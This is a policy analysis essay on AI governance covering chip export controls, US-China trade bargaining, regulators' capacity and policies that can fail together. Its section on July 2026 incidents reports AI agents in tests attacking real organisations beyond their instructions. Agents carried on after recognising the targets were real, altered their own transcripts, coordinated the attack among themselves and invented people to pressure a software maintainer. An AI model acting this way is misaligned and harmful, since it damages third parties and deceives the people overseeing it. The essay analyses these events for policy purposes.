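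A company that is short of chips can still train one strong model by using most of its chips on it, but it may then have too few left to run experiments or serve customers. Benchmark scores would reflect little of that shortage, so the supporters' reading seems better on the whole.

The new rule on rented chips should be a better test. If rented Blackwells were important and the US government enforces the February deadline, Chinese models released later in 2027 should fall further behind. If the models don't, then probably either better training methods, distillation or domestic chips have made up the difference, or Chinese developers are getting the chips some other way.

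### Policies that depend on the chokepoint

Several policies besides export controls benefit indirectly from control of the chip supply, because it helps keep frontier development at companies that American regulators know. If a developer in Shenzhen made the best models, the three state laws would still apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, but officials would learn little through those laws about the most dangerous models. CAISI's testing agreements would have the same problem. The EU's duties would reach further because they cover any provider that places a model on the European market, although a Chinese developer could decide to stay out of that market.

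A treaty that counted chips would depend on the chokepoint more directly. As long as nearly all advanced chips come from TSMC and a few memory makers, inspectors can start from sales records. They could then use location tracking, which an industry group including Nvidia once said might be infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some data-centre customers outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips for government audits.

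Neither method would find Huawei's chips or smuggled chips that lack tracking. At the speed assumed above, DeepSeek's planned cluster could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days, so a treaty that banned such runs would need inspectors in Chinese data centres and probably in Chinese chip factories. If Dassen is right that cutting off sales speeds up domestic production, tighter export controls could make a future treaty harder to verify.

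### Trading the controls away

Wiblin argues that stronger export controls would improve America's position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. That is plausible, but the controls are already part of a wider trade negotiation in which China also holds chokepoints. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. Semiconductor makers use some of these materials, so China can put pressure on the same supply chain by restricting exports of them.

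China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in apparent retaliation for wider American chip controls, and restricted rare earths in 2025. The pressure helped make the US government back down in that year's trade war, and the two countries agreed to a truce. China has suspended the minerals ban until 27 January 2027, but its general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The Chinese government says the November rule on rented chips broke understandings between the two leaders, and has threatened countermeasures.

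The US government has an incentive to give up chip controls for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Trump agreed to the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping. Before their November 2026 meeting, he put off tougher chip limits and told reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before arriving, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Such a concession is hard to take back, because chips keep working after a licence expires. It also weakens the position Wiblin wants to strengthen, because China has little reason to accept limits on its AI developers in exchange for chips it may get anyway by supplying minerals or buying farm goods.

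The controls would also be difficult to trade for a treaty. If the United States lifted them in exchange for China's agreement, it would give up much of its ability to punish a breach just as the treaty began. It could instead offer to sell only chips that report their location, so that inspectors could keep counting them. But China would then have to let an American company track the hardware in its data centres, and in 2026 it was reluctant to allow imports of even the H200.

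## A human wrongdoer behind the harm

Export officials check who is buying a chip because some buyers would do harm with it. Many other AI policies similarly assume that serious harm happens only when someone wants it, so a government or company can prevent the harm by identifying that person, refusing to help them or threatening to punish them.

Hackers and terrorists have always been people, so the assumption that a human wrongdoer is behind the harm rarely needed stating. But between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that AI agents being tested had taken hostile action against real organisations that nobody had told them to target.

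### Policies aimed at a person

Vetted access depends most on this assumption, because it does little to prevent harm when an honest customer's agent does something the customer never asked for. Usage policies and account bans have the same limitation.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. A model has no harmful request to refuse if it causes harm while carrying out a harmless one, such as "solve this puzzle." Classifiers depend less on a wrongdoer because they can catch harmful actions that nobody requested, as long as they are switched on.

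Export law relies on checking the buyer or end user. The November rule on rented chips, for example, depends on whether a data centre's customers are Chinese. Such a check finds nothing when an American company runs its own model on its own chips.

Capability thresholds often concern how a model could help a malicious person, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) links the White House's recent push for testing before release to AI's growing ability to assist human hackers. Testing before release makes sense for that danger because outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it. But it misses harm that a model does while only its developer is using it.

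Criminal law traditionally presumes a human agent responsible for the wrong, as Just Security explains. In Britain, the basic hacking offence requires a person who intends to access a program or data, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026).

### Misuse, accidents and agents that exceed their instructions

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model break into a hospital's network. In an accident, nobody wants the harm. The system does roughly what its operators told it to, but they made a mistake, such as connecting it to a real network instead of a simulated one.

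An AI agent can also take steps that its operators didn't authorise, even without a malicious aim. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a "rogue" agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope.

Vetting customers can stop a criminal, but it can't correct a wrongly connected network or keep an agent within its instructions. The July cases involved operator mistakes and agents exceeding their instructions, in different proportions.

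### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had authorised the agents to attack a target program in an isolated environment, without internet access or contact with each other. To measure their full ability, it had turned off safeguards it uses for customers. The company's first statement described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*).

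Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had been stuck on tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They had found a way to get the right answer by cheating, but believed the scoring system would reject an answer they hadn't reached by the intended method. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive. It adds that the scoring system didn't check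 the method, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, then joined in anyway. One paused until another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An investigator looking for the person who gave that order would find only a message from one program to another.

The investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and some of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

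The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the test, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did and reported it to law enforcement. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, it believed for five days that it was under criminal attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model. The attacking agents were running without these safeguards.

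OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI says that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to a cyber test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, but resumed cyber testing two days later, after some repairs. Staff may have found the activity less alarming because they knew it came from the company's own test and not from an intruder.

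No misuse policy could have stopped the attack at the start, because the user was OpenAI itself, not a customer it could reject. Filters could have helped once the attack was under way. OpenAI says its customer safeguards would have flagged the dangerous output. In its preliminary experiments, the tools and instructions from its coding product also reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99 percent.

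### Who is liable for an agent?

The law could apply only after the agents had acted. According to Alston & Bird, a person who knowingly did what the agents did would be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the company could be liable when the agent acted without direct human instruction.

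Schneier on Security asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges, and compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that a student released onto the internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because the student released his program on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests British law may have a gap, and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do such harm.

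Incident reporting doesn't require a guilty person, but California officials decided that the attack fell below the state's threshold. The remaining argument for a mandatory report is that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found it hard to judge whether OpenAI had to report the breach, partly because the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had looked for ways to falsify their records and had altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. These findings strengthen the argument that OpenAI had to report the breach, but the agents were trying to fool the scoring system, and an increase in catastrophic risk is still hard to show.

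### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, its models broke into real systems at a total of three organisations.

Anthropic told the models to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's network. It also told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the set-up. The models found real systems online and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

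At one organisation, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. In the last incident, the model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as intended. That fairly describes how they began, but in one incident the model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on. The newest model was the one that stopped by itself, which is encouraging, although Anthropic warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

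The earliest incident took place in April, so roughly three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything, so they had no reason to call the police or report an incident. Nobody could have closed the attacker's account either, since Anthropic was running the tests on its own models. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks, but it had left them off to measure what the models could do.

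### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools for attacking a simulated network. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought it needed to.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 test runs, which covered seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, so the one-in-five rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere.

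In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute doesn't know exactly when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Some agents had instructions that wrongly made the task look impossible, but others went beyond their task even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

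Vetting schemes exist to approve users like AISI. The developers had let AISI disable their filters because they trusted it, and AISI had a legitimate reason to do so. GitHub's usage policy did apply, because the agent had submitted its code there. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms and helped remove what they had left behind, but only after AISI alerted it.

### The case for keeping the focus on misuse

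All three organisations were running difficult cyber tests with safeguards off, and each had made mistakes in setting them up. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, which considers only the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, argues that two cases don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

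On this view, testers need to fix their set-ups, and governments have little reason to rewrite policies meant for criminals. But the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was researching medical spending, so the problem isn't confined to cyber tests. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, and the conditions behind the July cases may become more common as companies give agents harder tasks and more access.

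People who misuse computers have also done much more documented harm than these agents, which injured nobody and mostly failed or did limited damage. OpenAI expects human attackers to copy the agents' techniques, so those techniques will probably add to that harm. This is a strong reason to keep vetting customers and blocking dangerous requests, even though neither would have prevented the July attacks.

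The best objection is that many defences work whoever the attacker is. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and the maintainer rejected malicious code without knowing that its author was a machine. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These defences are valuable, but they depend on people acting on what they see. OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and let the test continue. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome, and only narrowly. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

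### Trusted users with fewer safeguards

The misuse policies failed in all three cases for closely related reasons.

| Policy | Why it did not stop the agents |
|---|---|
| Vetted access | The user was the developer or a trusted tester |
| Usage policies and account bans | No customer had broken the developer's rules |
| Refusals and filters | Testers had reduced or disabled safeguards to measure full ability |
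| Testing before release | The harm happened during testing |
| Export checks | No prohibited buyer was involved |
| Criminal law | It applies only afterwards, and may require a person's intent |

In engineering terms, the root cause of this common-cause failure was that an agent acted against outsiders without a human attacker's instructions. The coupling factor, which made the policies fail together, was that they depended on finding a hostile person or on safeguards that developers relax for people they trust. Another customer check would therefore have made no difference.

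Export controls can affect models as well as buyers. In June, the Trump administration used them to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, according to Lawfare. But a developer can still run a model internally when public access is restricted.

The state laws and the EU's duties can apply without a human wrongdoer, but the state laws' reporting thresholds were too high to clearly cover even the Hugging Face breach.

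Toner suggests running today's pre-release tests regularly, perhaps quarterly, on the best models inside each company. She also points to the regulators who work inside large banks as a possible template for AI oversight. Both ideas would cover internal use, but the July agents did their damage during tests, so more frequent testing would create more opportunities for harm unless developers improved containment.

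Vetted access could make the problem worse. If a developer responds to the threat of misuse by giving trusted organisations its most capable models with fewer filters, more agents will run in the conditions that AISI now considers risky. An organisation could pass every background check and still be unable to control its agents.

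## Governments able to carry out the policies

Government testing, state disclosure laws, the duties the EU imposes, chip export controls and any treaty all need state capacity, or officials with the means to do the work. Capacity differs from authority, the legal power to act, and from will, the wish to use that power. AISI, for example, has plenty of skilled testers but can't order a company to do anything.

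More capacity, such as a bigger team of testers, doesn't help where authority or will is missing. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US testing centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision.

The portfolio asks governments to do five main things:

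- test frontier models, and build new tests as the old ones become too easy
- read developers' safety frameworks and judge whether they are adequate
- investigate incidents
- inspect chip shipments and find out where the chips end up
- act on what they learn within days

Small offices find it hard to act quickly. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports achieves little if nobody reads the reports for a week. Australian officials took almost 36 hours just to find OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

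### Testers in Washington and London

The US testing centre, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI this autumn, gets $10 million a year. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now does both jobs. In July, Transformer put this year's funding at about $15 million because it counted part of a two-year loan. Transformer dates the halt in publishing to June, although the centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI came out in July.

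Some of these problems come from a lack of will. Keeping reports private saves little money, and Transformer links the director's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he used to work. The centre still has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But it has lost people this year, and will probably find it harder to replace them without a permanent head or any public output.

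AISI is much larger than CAISSI. Its budget is about eight times CAISSI's according to the Associated Press article, and almost six times the higher July figure according to Transformer. Both comparisons imply $80 million to $90 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees in May and £360 million of government backing. Transformer says AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff, which would give CAISSI about 30 people.

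The difference shows in their results. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have given the companies findings that they didn't publish, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Even AISI lacks some of what it needs. Its researchers don't learn how companies train their best models, and in July its own agents acted against outsiders for three days before its staff noticed. Nobody has a standard way to test agents. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Checking every step takes far more of a small team's time than checking only the final answer.

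### Europe's new powers

The European Union has strong authority but a small team, the opposite of the UK's problem. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

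The office had about 145 staff in August, but only about 35 of them supervised the most powerful models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number at 36. The EU is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Even if all 38 join the existing 36, the team of 74 will be less than half the 160 that eight think tanks have asked for by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). The think tanks want strong enforcement, so their figure is better read as a request than as a measured need. Hiring is slow because the EU's fixed pay scales can't match what AI companies pay.

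The EU's AI Office is small, but it sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests went to some of the leading developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a proper summary of their training data.

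But officials can write to 30 companies much more easily than they can check the replies. If a reply isn't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, which requires the kind of testers it is struggling to hire.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible advice for an office of 36 people, but it makes the office more dependent on knowing which companies those are, because staff who watch only the known leaders will miss a dangerous model from anyone else. Choosing which risks to focus on involves a similar trade-off. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Dagens PS that the Commission shouldn't spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity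 and loss of control just because they are in the headlines.

### Chip investigators

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, enforces American chip controls. It has fewer than 200 special agents, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), and they investigate illegal exports of all kinds, including aircraft parts and software. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, bureau head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. The November rule on rented chips will add to their caseload.

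RedState, drawing on reporting by *The Atlantic*, says three or four agents at a time have joined the security detail of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department calls the arrangement temporary and says he faced unusually serious threats. Three or four agents are about 2 percent of the total, and nobody has shown that a smuggling case suffered. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left in 18 months. Those departures probably matter more, because they included experts on semiconductors and export enforcement. On 20 November, the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how the bureau oversees advanced chips.

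BIS has asked Congress to raise its budget from $235 million to $450 million in fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The money would pay for 290 more agents, 57 analysts and 38 engineers who could testify in criminal trials, and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that the request does nothing about the existing backlog of licence applications. Congress had not approved the request by late November.

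The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which it can cite as a sign that it manages with the resources it has. But the totals depend on a few big cases, such as a recent $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials. They are also a poor measure of how many chips smugglers get past the agents.

More investigators wouldn't necessarily have sped up the blacklisting of the suspected chip smuggler Megaspeed. The Treasury, State and War departments and the US Trade Representative all supported it, but the authority belonged to the Commerce Department, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "has the pen." In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. If they are right, doubling the number of investigators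 could produce more cases that Commerce doesn't act on.

### The same few evaluators

Budgets in Washington, London, Brussels and Albany are largely separate, so a cut in one doesn't weaken the others. In this respect, the assumption that governments have enough capacity can fail in one place and still hold elsewhere. Exceptions include the Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the chip investigators, so a single secretary's priorities affect both model testing and export controls.

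The policies also draw on the same few outside evaluators, which is a less visible link between them. METR has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of its researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, and it supplied the set-up behind Anthropic's three break-ins. If a firm like Irregular reused a faulty set-up for several customers, the fault could mislead several companies and governments about their models.

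Demand for these evaluators is about to jump. At a meeting in December, the six signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They have until 31 January to set minimum standards for their internal controls, so some auditors may start before they know which standards to audit against. Illinois's yearly audits will add to the demand from 2028, as would the testing that California's governor has proposed. The CSET study warned about this kind of overload.

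Auditors are also prone to conflicts of interest. Developers pay them under the Illinois law, and the Associated Press notes that developers can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. An auditing firm with two or three large customers has a reason not to upset any of them.

People also move between the companies, the governments and the groups that advise them. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. One person who wrote or advised on the study of SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another at Anthropic and a third at OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them learned at the companies that build them. But a scandal that discredited one leading evaluator would cast doubt on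 every policy that used its findings.

Uncompetitive pay could cause staff shortages throughout AI governance. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. If fewer people were willing to do that, testing centres, regulators and independent auditors would all lose staff to AI companies.

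### Four ways to fill the gap

AISI is the best evidence that governments can build capacity quickly if they decide to. It was announced in November 2023 and had roughly 100 employees by May 2026. Money needn't always be an obstacle. New York charges the largest developers for its new AI office, and Lutnick claims that export agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines.

Still, two and a half years is a long time in AI, where models can go from always failing a cyber test to routinely passing it within months. American lawmakers were also moving slowly in July. One bill would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million, and a draft bill that had not been introduced would authorise $100 million. Governments can lose capacity faster than they build it. TechTarget's *News brief* reported in June 2025 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had lost about 1,000 of its 3,200 employees in the first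 months of the second Trump administration.

States can fill some of the federal gaps. New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and its new evaluation centre at Binghamton University has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. That is more than five times CAISSI's yearly allocation, though the $55 million isn't an annual budget. The centre will help the state's new AI office review companies' safety frameworks, work that few American officials have been doing. But states can't take over export controls, and they have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the federal government.

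AI tools can also make a small team more productive. AISI's testers already use an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of automated questions to get past its safeguards. Such tools help most when there is too much for people to read, as with the long records that agents leave. They are less dependable for difficult judgements, and the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack were often unreliable. A regulator that used OpenAI's model to check OpenAI's work would also depend on the company's cooperation in a new way, and might miss the same problems the model misses.

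Private auditors could do much of the testing in place of officials. The $100 million draft would have CAISSI license auditors and require frontier developers to use one, though Transformer notes that developers wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Only a government can force a company to fix the problems an auditor finds. Using auditors would reduce the number of officials needed, but those who remain would need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

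### Policies that need the least capacity

The table orders the policies roughly from least to most government work. It lists two parts of the state disclosure laws separately because they differ so much.

| Policy | What governments have to do |
|---|---|
| Company frameworks and vetted access | Nothing, while they remain voluntary |
| Published safety frameworks | Sue a developer that breaks its own framework |
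| Compute thresholds | Check a figure that the developer reports |
| Incident reporting | Read reports within days and investigate the serious ones |
| EU duties | Judge developers' evaluations, and repeat them if necessary |
| Government testing | Employ testers who can keep building harder tests |
| Chip export controls | Assess licences and trace chips through many countries |
| Treaty limiting training | Send inspectors into foreign data centres |

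Overseeing published frameworks takes few officials because outsiders can do some of the checking, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's missing risk tiers. California's incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't help check them.

The policies at the top of the table need little from governments, mainly because developers do the work. Export controls need many investigators but no cooperation from AI developers. Each of the eight policies coded earlier assumes a capable government, cooperative developers, or both. A government that chooses policies to suit a small staff therefore relies more on the companies and has fewer people to notice if one stops cooperating.

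## Events that could break several assumptions at once

Assumptions other than state capacity and developers' cooperation are also linked. One event can undermine several of them at once, so policies can fail together even when each depends on a different assumption.

Suppose two redundant policies rest on different assumptions, each with an invented 0.15 chance of being false. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.0225. Now suppose a single event, with a 0.10 chance of happening, would make both false. If each assumption still has a 0.15 chance of being false overall, and the two are otherwise independent, the chance that both are false rises to 0.103, more than four times as high.

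Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that policymakers often foresee the forces behind a crisis but fail to plan for the events those forces produce. One way to plan is to trace each force, link by link, to the policies it would affect. The labels below show how well supported each link is. "Observed" means it has already happened at least once, "argued" means there is a reasoned case for it but little direct evidence, and "speculative" means it is only possible.

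### Faster capability growth

Tests go out of date sooner when capabilities grow faster (observed). AISI's hardened network, for example, was out of date within months. Capability growth may also speed up (argued). Wiblin cites a new METR report as part of the evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, which would make research progress much faster.

Governments would then have less time to act (argued). A June 2026 executive order gives the US government early access to new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, according to giga.law's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. At GPT-6 Astra's pace, ten consecutive attempts at AISI's network would take nearly 18 of those days. If a later model took twice as long on each attempt, ten attempts would fit only if testers ran some in parallel, although GPT-6.2 Astra was quicker.

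Faster capability growth also makes diffusion riskier (argued). If open-weight models stay six months behind the best models, people still have six months to prepare for any one capability, but they have to prepare for more new capabilities in that time. The length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete now doubles about every six months. If it doubled every three, defenders would face two doublings in each six-month period instead of one.

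The lag might grow beyond six months. A developer that used its best models to speed up its own research might keep them in-house for longer (speculative). Dangerous capabilities would then spread more slowly, but regulators would have less visibility into the most advanced models.

### Commercial and US–China rivalry

Commercial rivalry has already weakened cooperation (observed), since Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Rivalry with China has made chip controls part of trade bargaining (observed), and the US government faces opposing pressures over them. Beijing denounced the plan to put three chip bills in the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Senate Democrats pressed President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls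 debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

A dispute over one assumption can threaten another. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes American companies' complaints that foreign competitors train on their models' outputs. Companies may be able to stop direct collection of these outputs fairly easily, but it is harder to stop a competitor from buying other people's conversations with a model. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (observed). If those countermeasures restricted minerals that chipmakers need, an American attempt to slow the spread of capabilities would put the chip supply at risk (speculative).

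Rivalry with China also affects the rules for American developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the administration's July 2025 action plan as a call to remove rules that hinder American leadership in AI (observed). The wish to stay ahead is therefore a reason both to tighten chip controls and to require less of frontier AI companies.

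### Federal policy and the 2026 midterms

One administration controls much of the American part of the portfolio. Its Commerce Department oversees CAISI and chip licences, and its Justice Department handles lawsuits against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump agreed to the H200 sales and ordered a task force set up to challenge state laws, so two parts of the portfolio came under pressure in the same month (observed).

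CAISI staff now report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry (speculative). Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

The Justice Department has also created a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose name uses the administration's preferred term for AI. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil AI cases and takes over the work of an AI task force announced in January, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A change in the new task force's priorities could therefore affect both prosecutions of foreign misuse and lawsuits against states (argued).

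Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to Lau and colleagues. They take control in January 2027 but remain 11 Senate votes and up to 31 House votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. They are also four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, which lets a Senate minority block most bills.

The election therefore changes who can investigate and fund AI policy more than it changes the policy itself. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the order against state laws, the Justice Department's litigation task force and the voluntary testing framework remain in place. But Congress controls spending, so a single funding bill could pay for more staff at CAISI and restrict lawsuits against state AI laws, which would support two assumptions at once (argued).

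WilmerHale expects the new majorities to question officials about chip licences, CAISI's independence and staff cuts at the cybersecurity agency CISA. Congress has also become less likely to override state AI laws, though opposition to doing so was already bipartisan. In July 2025, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on enforcing such laws.

Comprehensive legislation may still have to wait until after the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures could make frontier AI development harder for American officials to track if developers responded by training more of their models abroad (speculative).

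The AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip bills, would reduce the president's influence over the portfolio. The Commerce Department can now allow or block advanced chip exports without consulting Congress. The bill would give Congress a larger role and could make it harder for later administrations to loosen the rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

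### Stolen weights, week by week

Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of a closed model that is very good at cyberattacks. The developer discovers the theft three weeks later, and the thieves post the weights online a week after that. The timetable is invented. The status column rates how the theft would affect policies, not how likely it is.

| Week | Event | Policies that stop working | Status |
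|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thieves copy the weights | Monitoring, account bans and withdrawal, for the stolen copy | Observed with open-weight models |
| 1–2 | They remove the model's refusals and rent a few chips | Refusal training; compute thresholds and the rented-chip rule don't catch them | Observed for refusals, argued for the rest |
| 3 | The developer discovers the theft | The company's framework can't bring the copy back, and state reporting duties may not apply | Argued |
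| 4 | The thieves post the weights | Vetted access, at every company restricting the same capability | Argued |
| 5–8 | Other people adapt the model | Disclosure laws miss most of the people now running it | Argued |
| 9 onwards | Competitors drop restrictions that no longer seem useful | More company frameworks | Speculative |

The thieves gain most in the first few weeks, when nobody else knows about the theft. Anthropic recently disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could find the accounts partly because it runs the models itself. It couldn't see how people used a stolen copy. The rented-chip rule wouldn't help either, because the thieves would need only a few chips.

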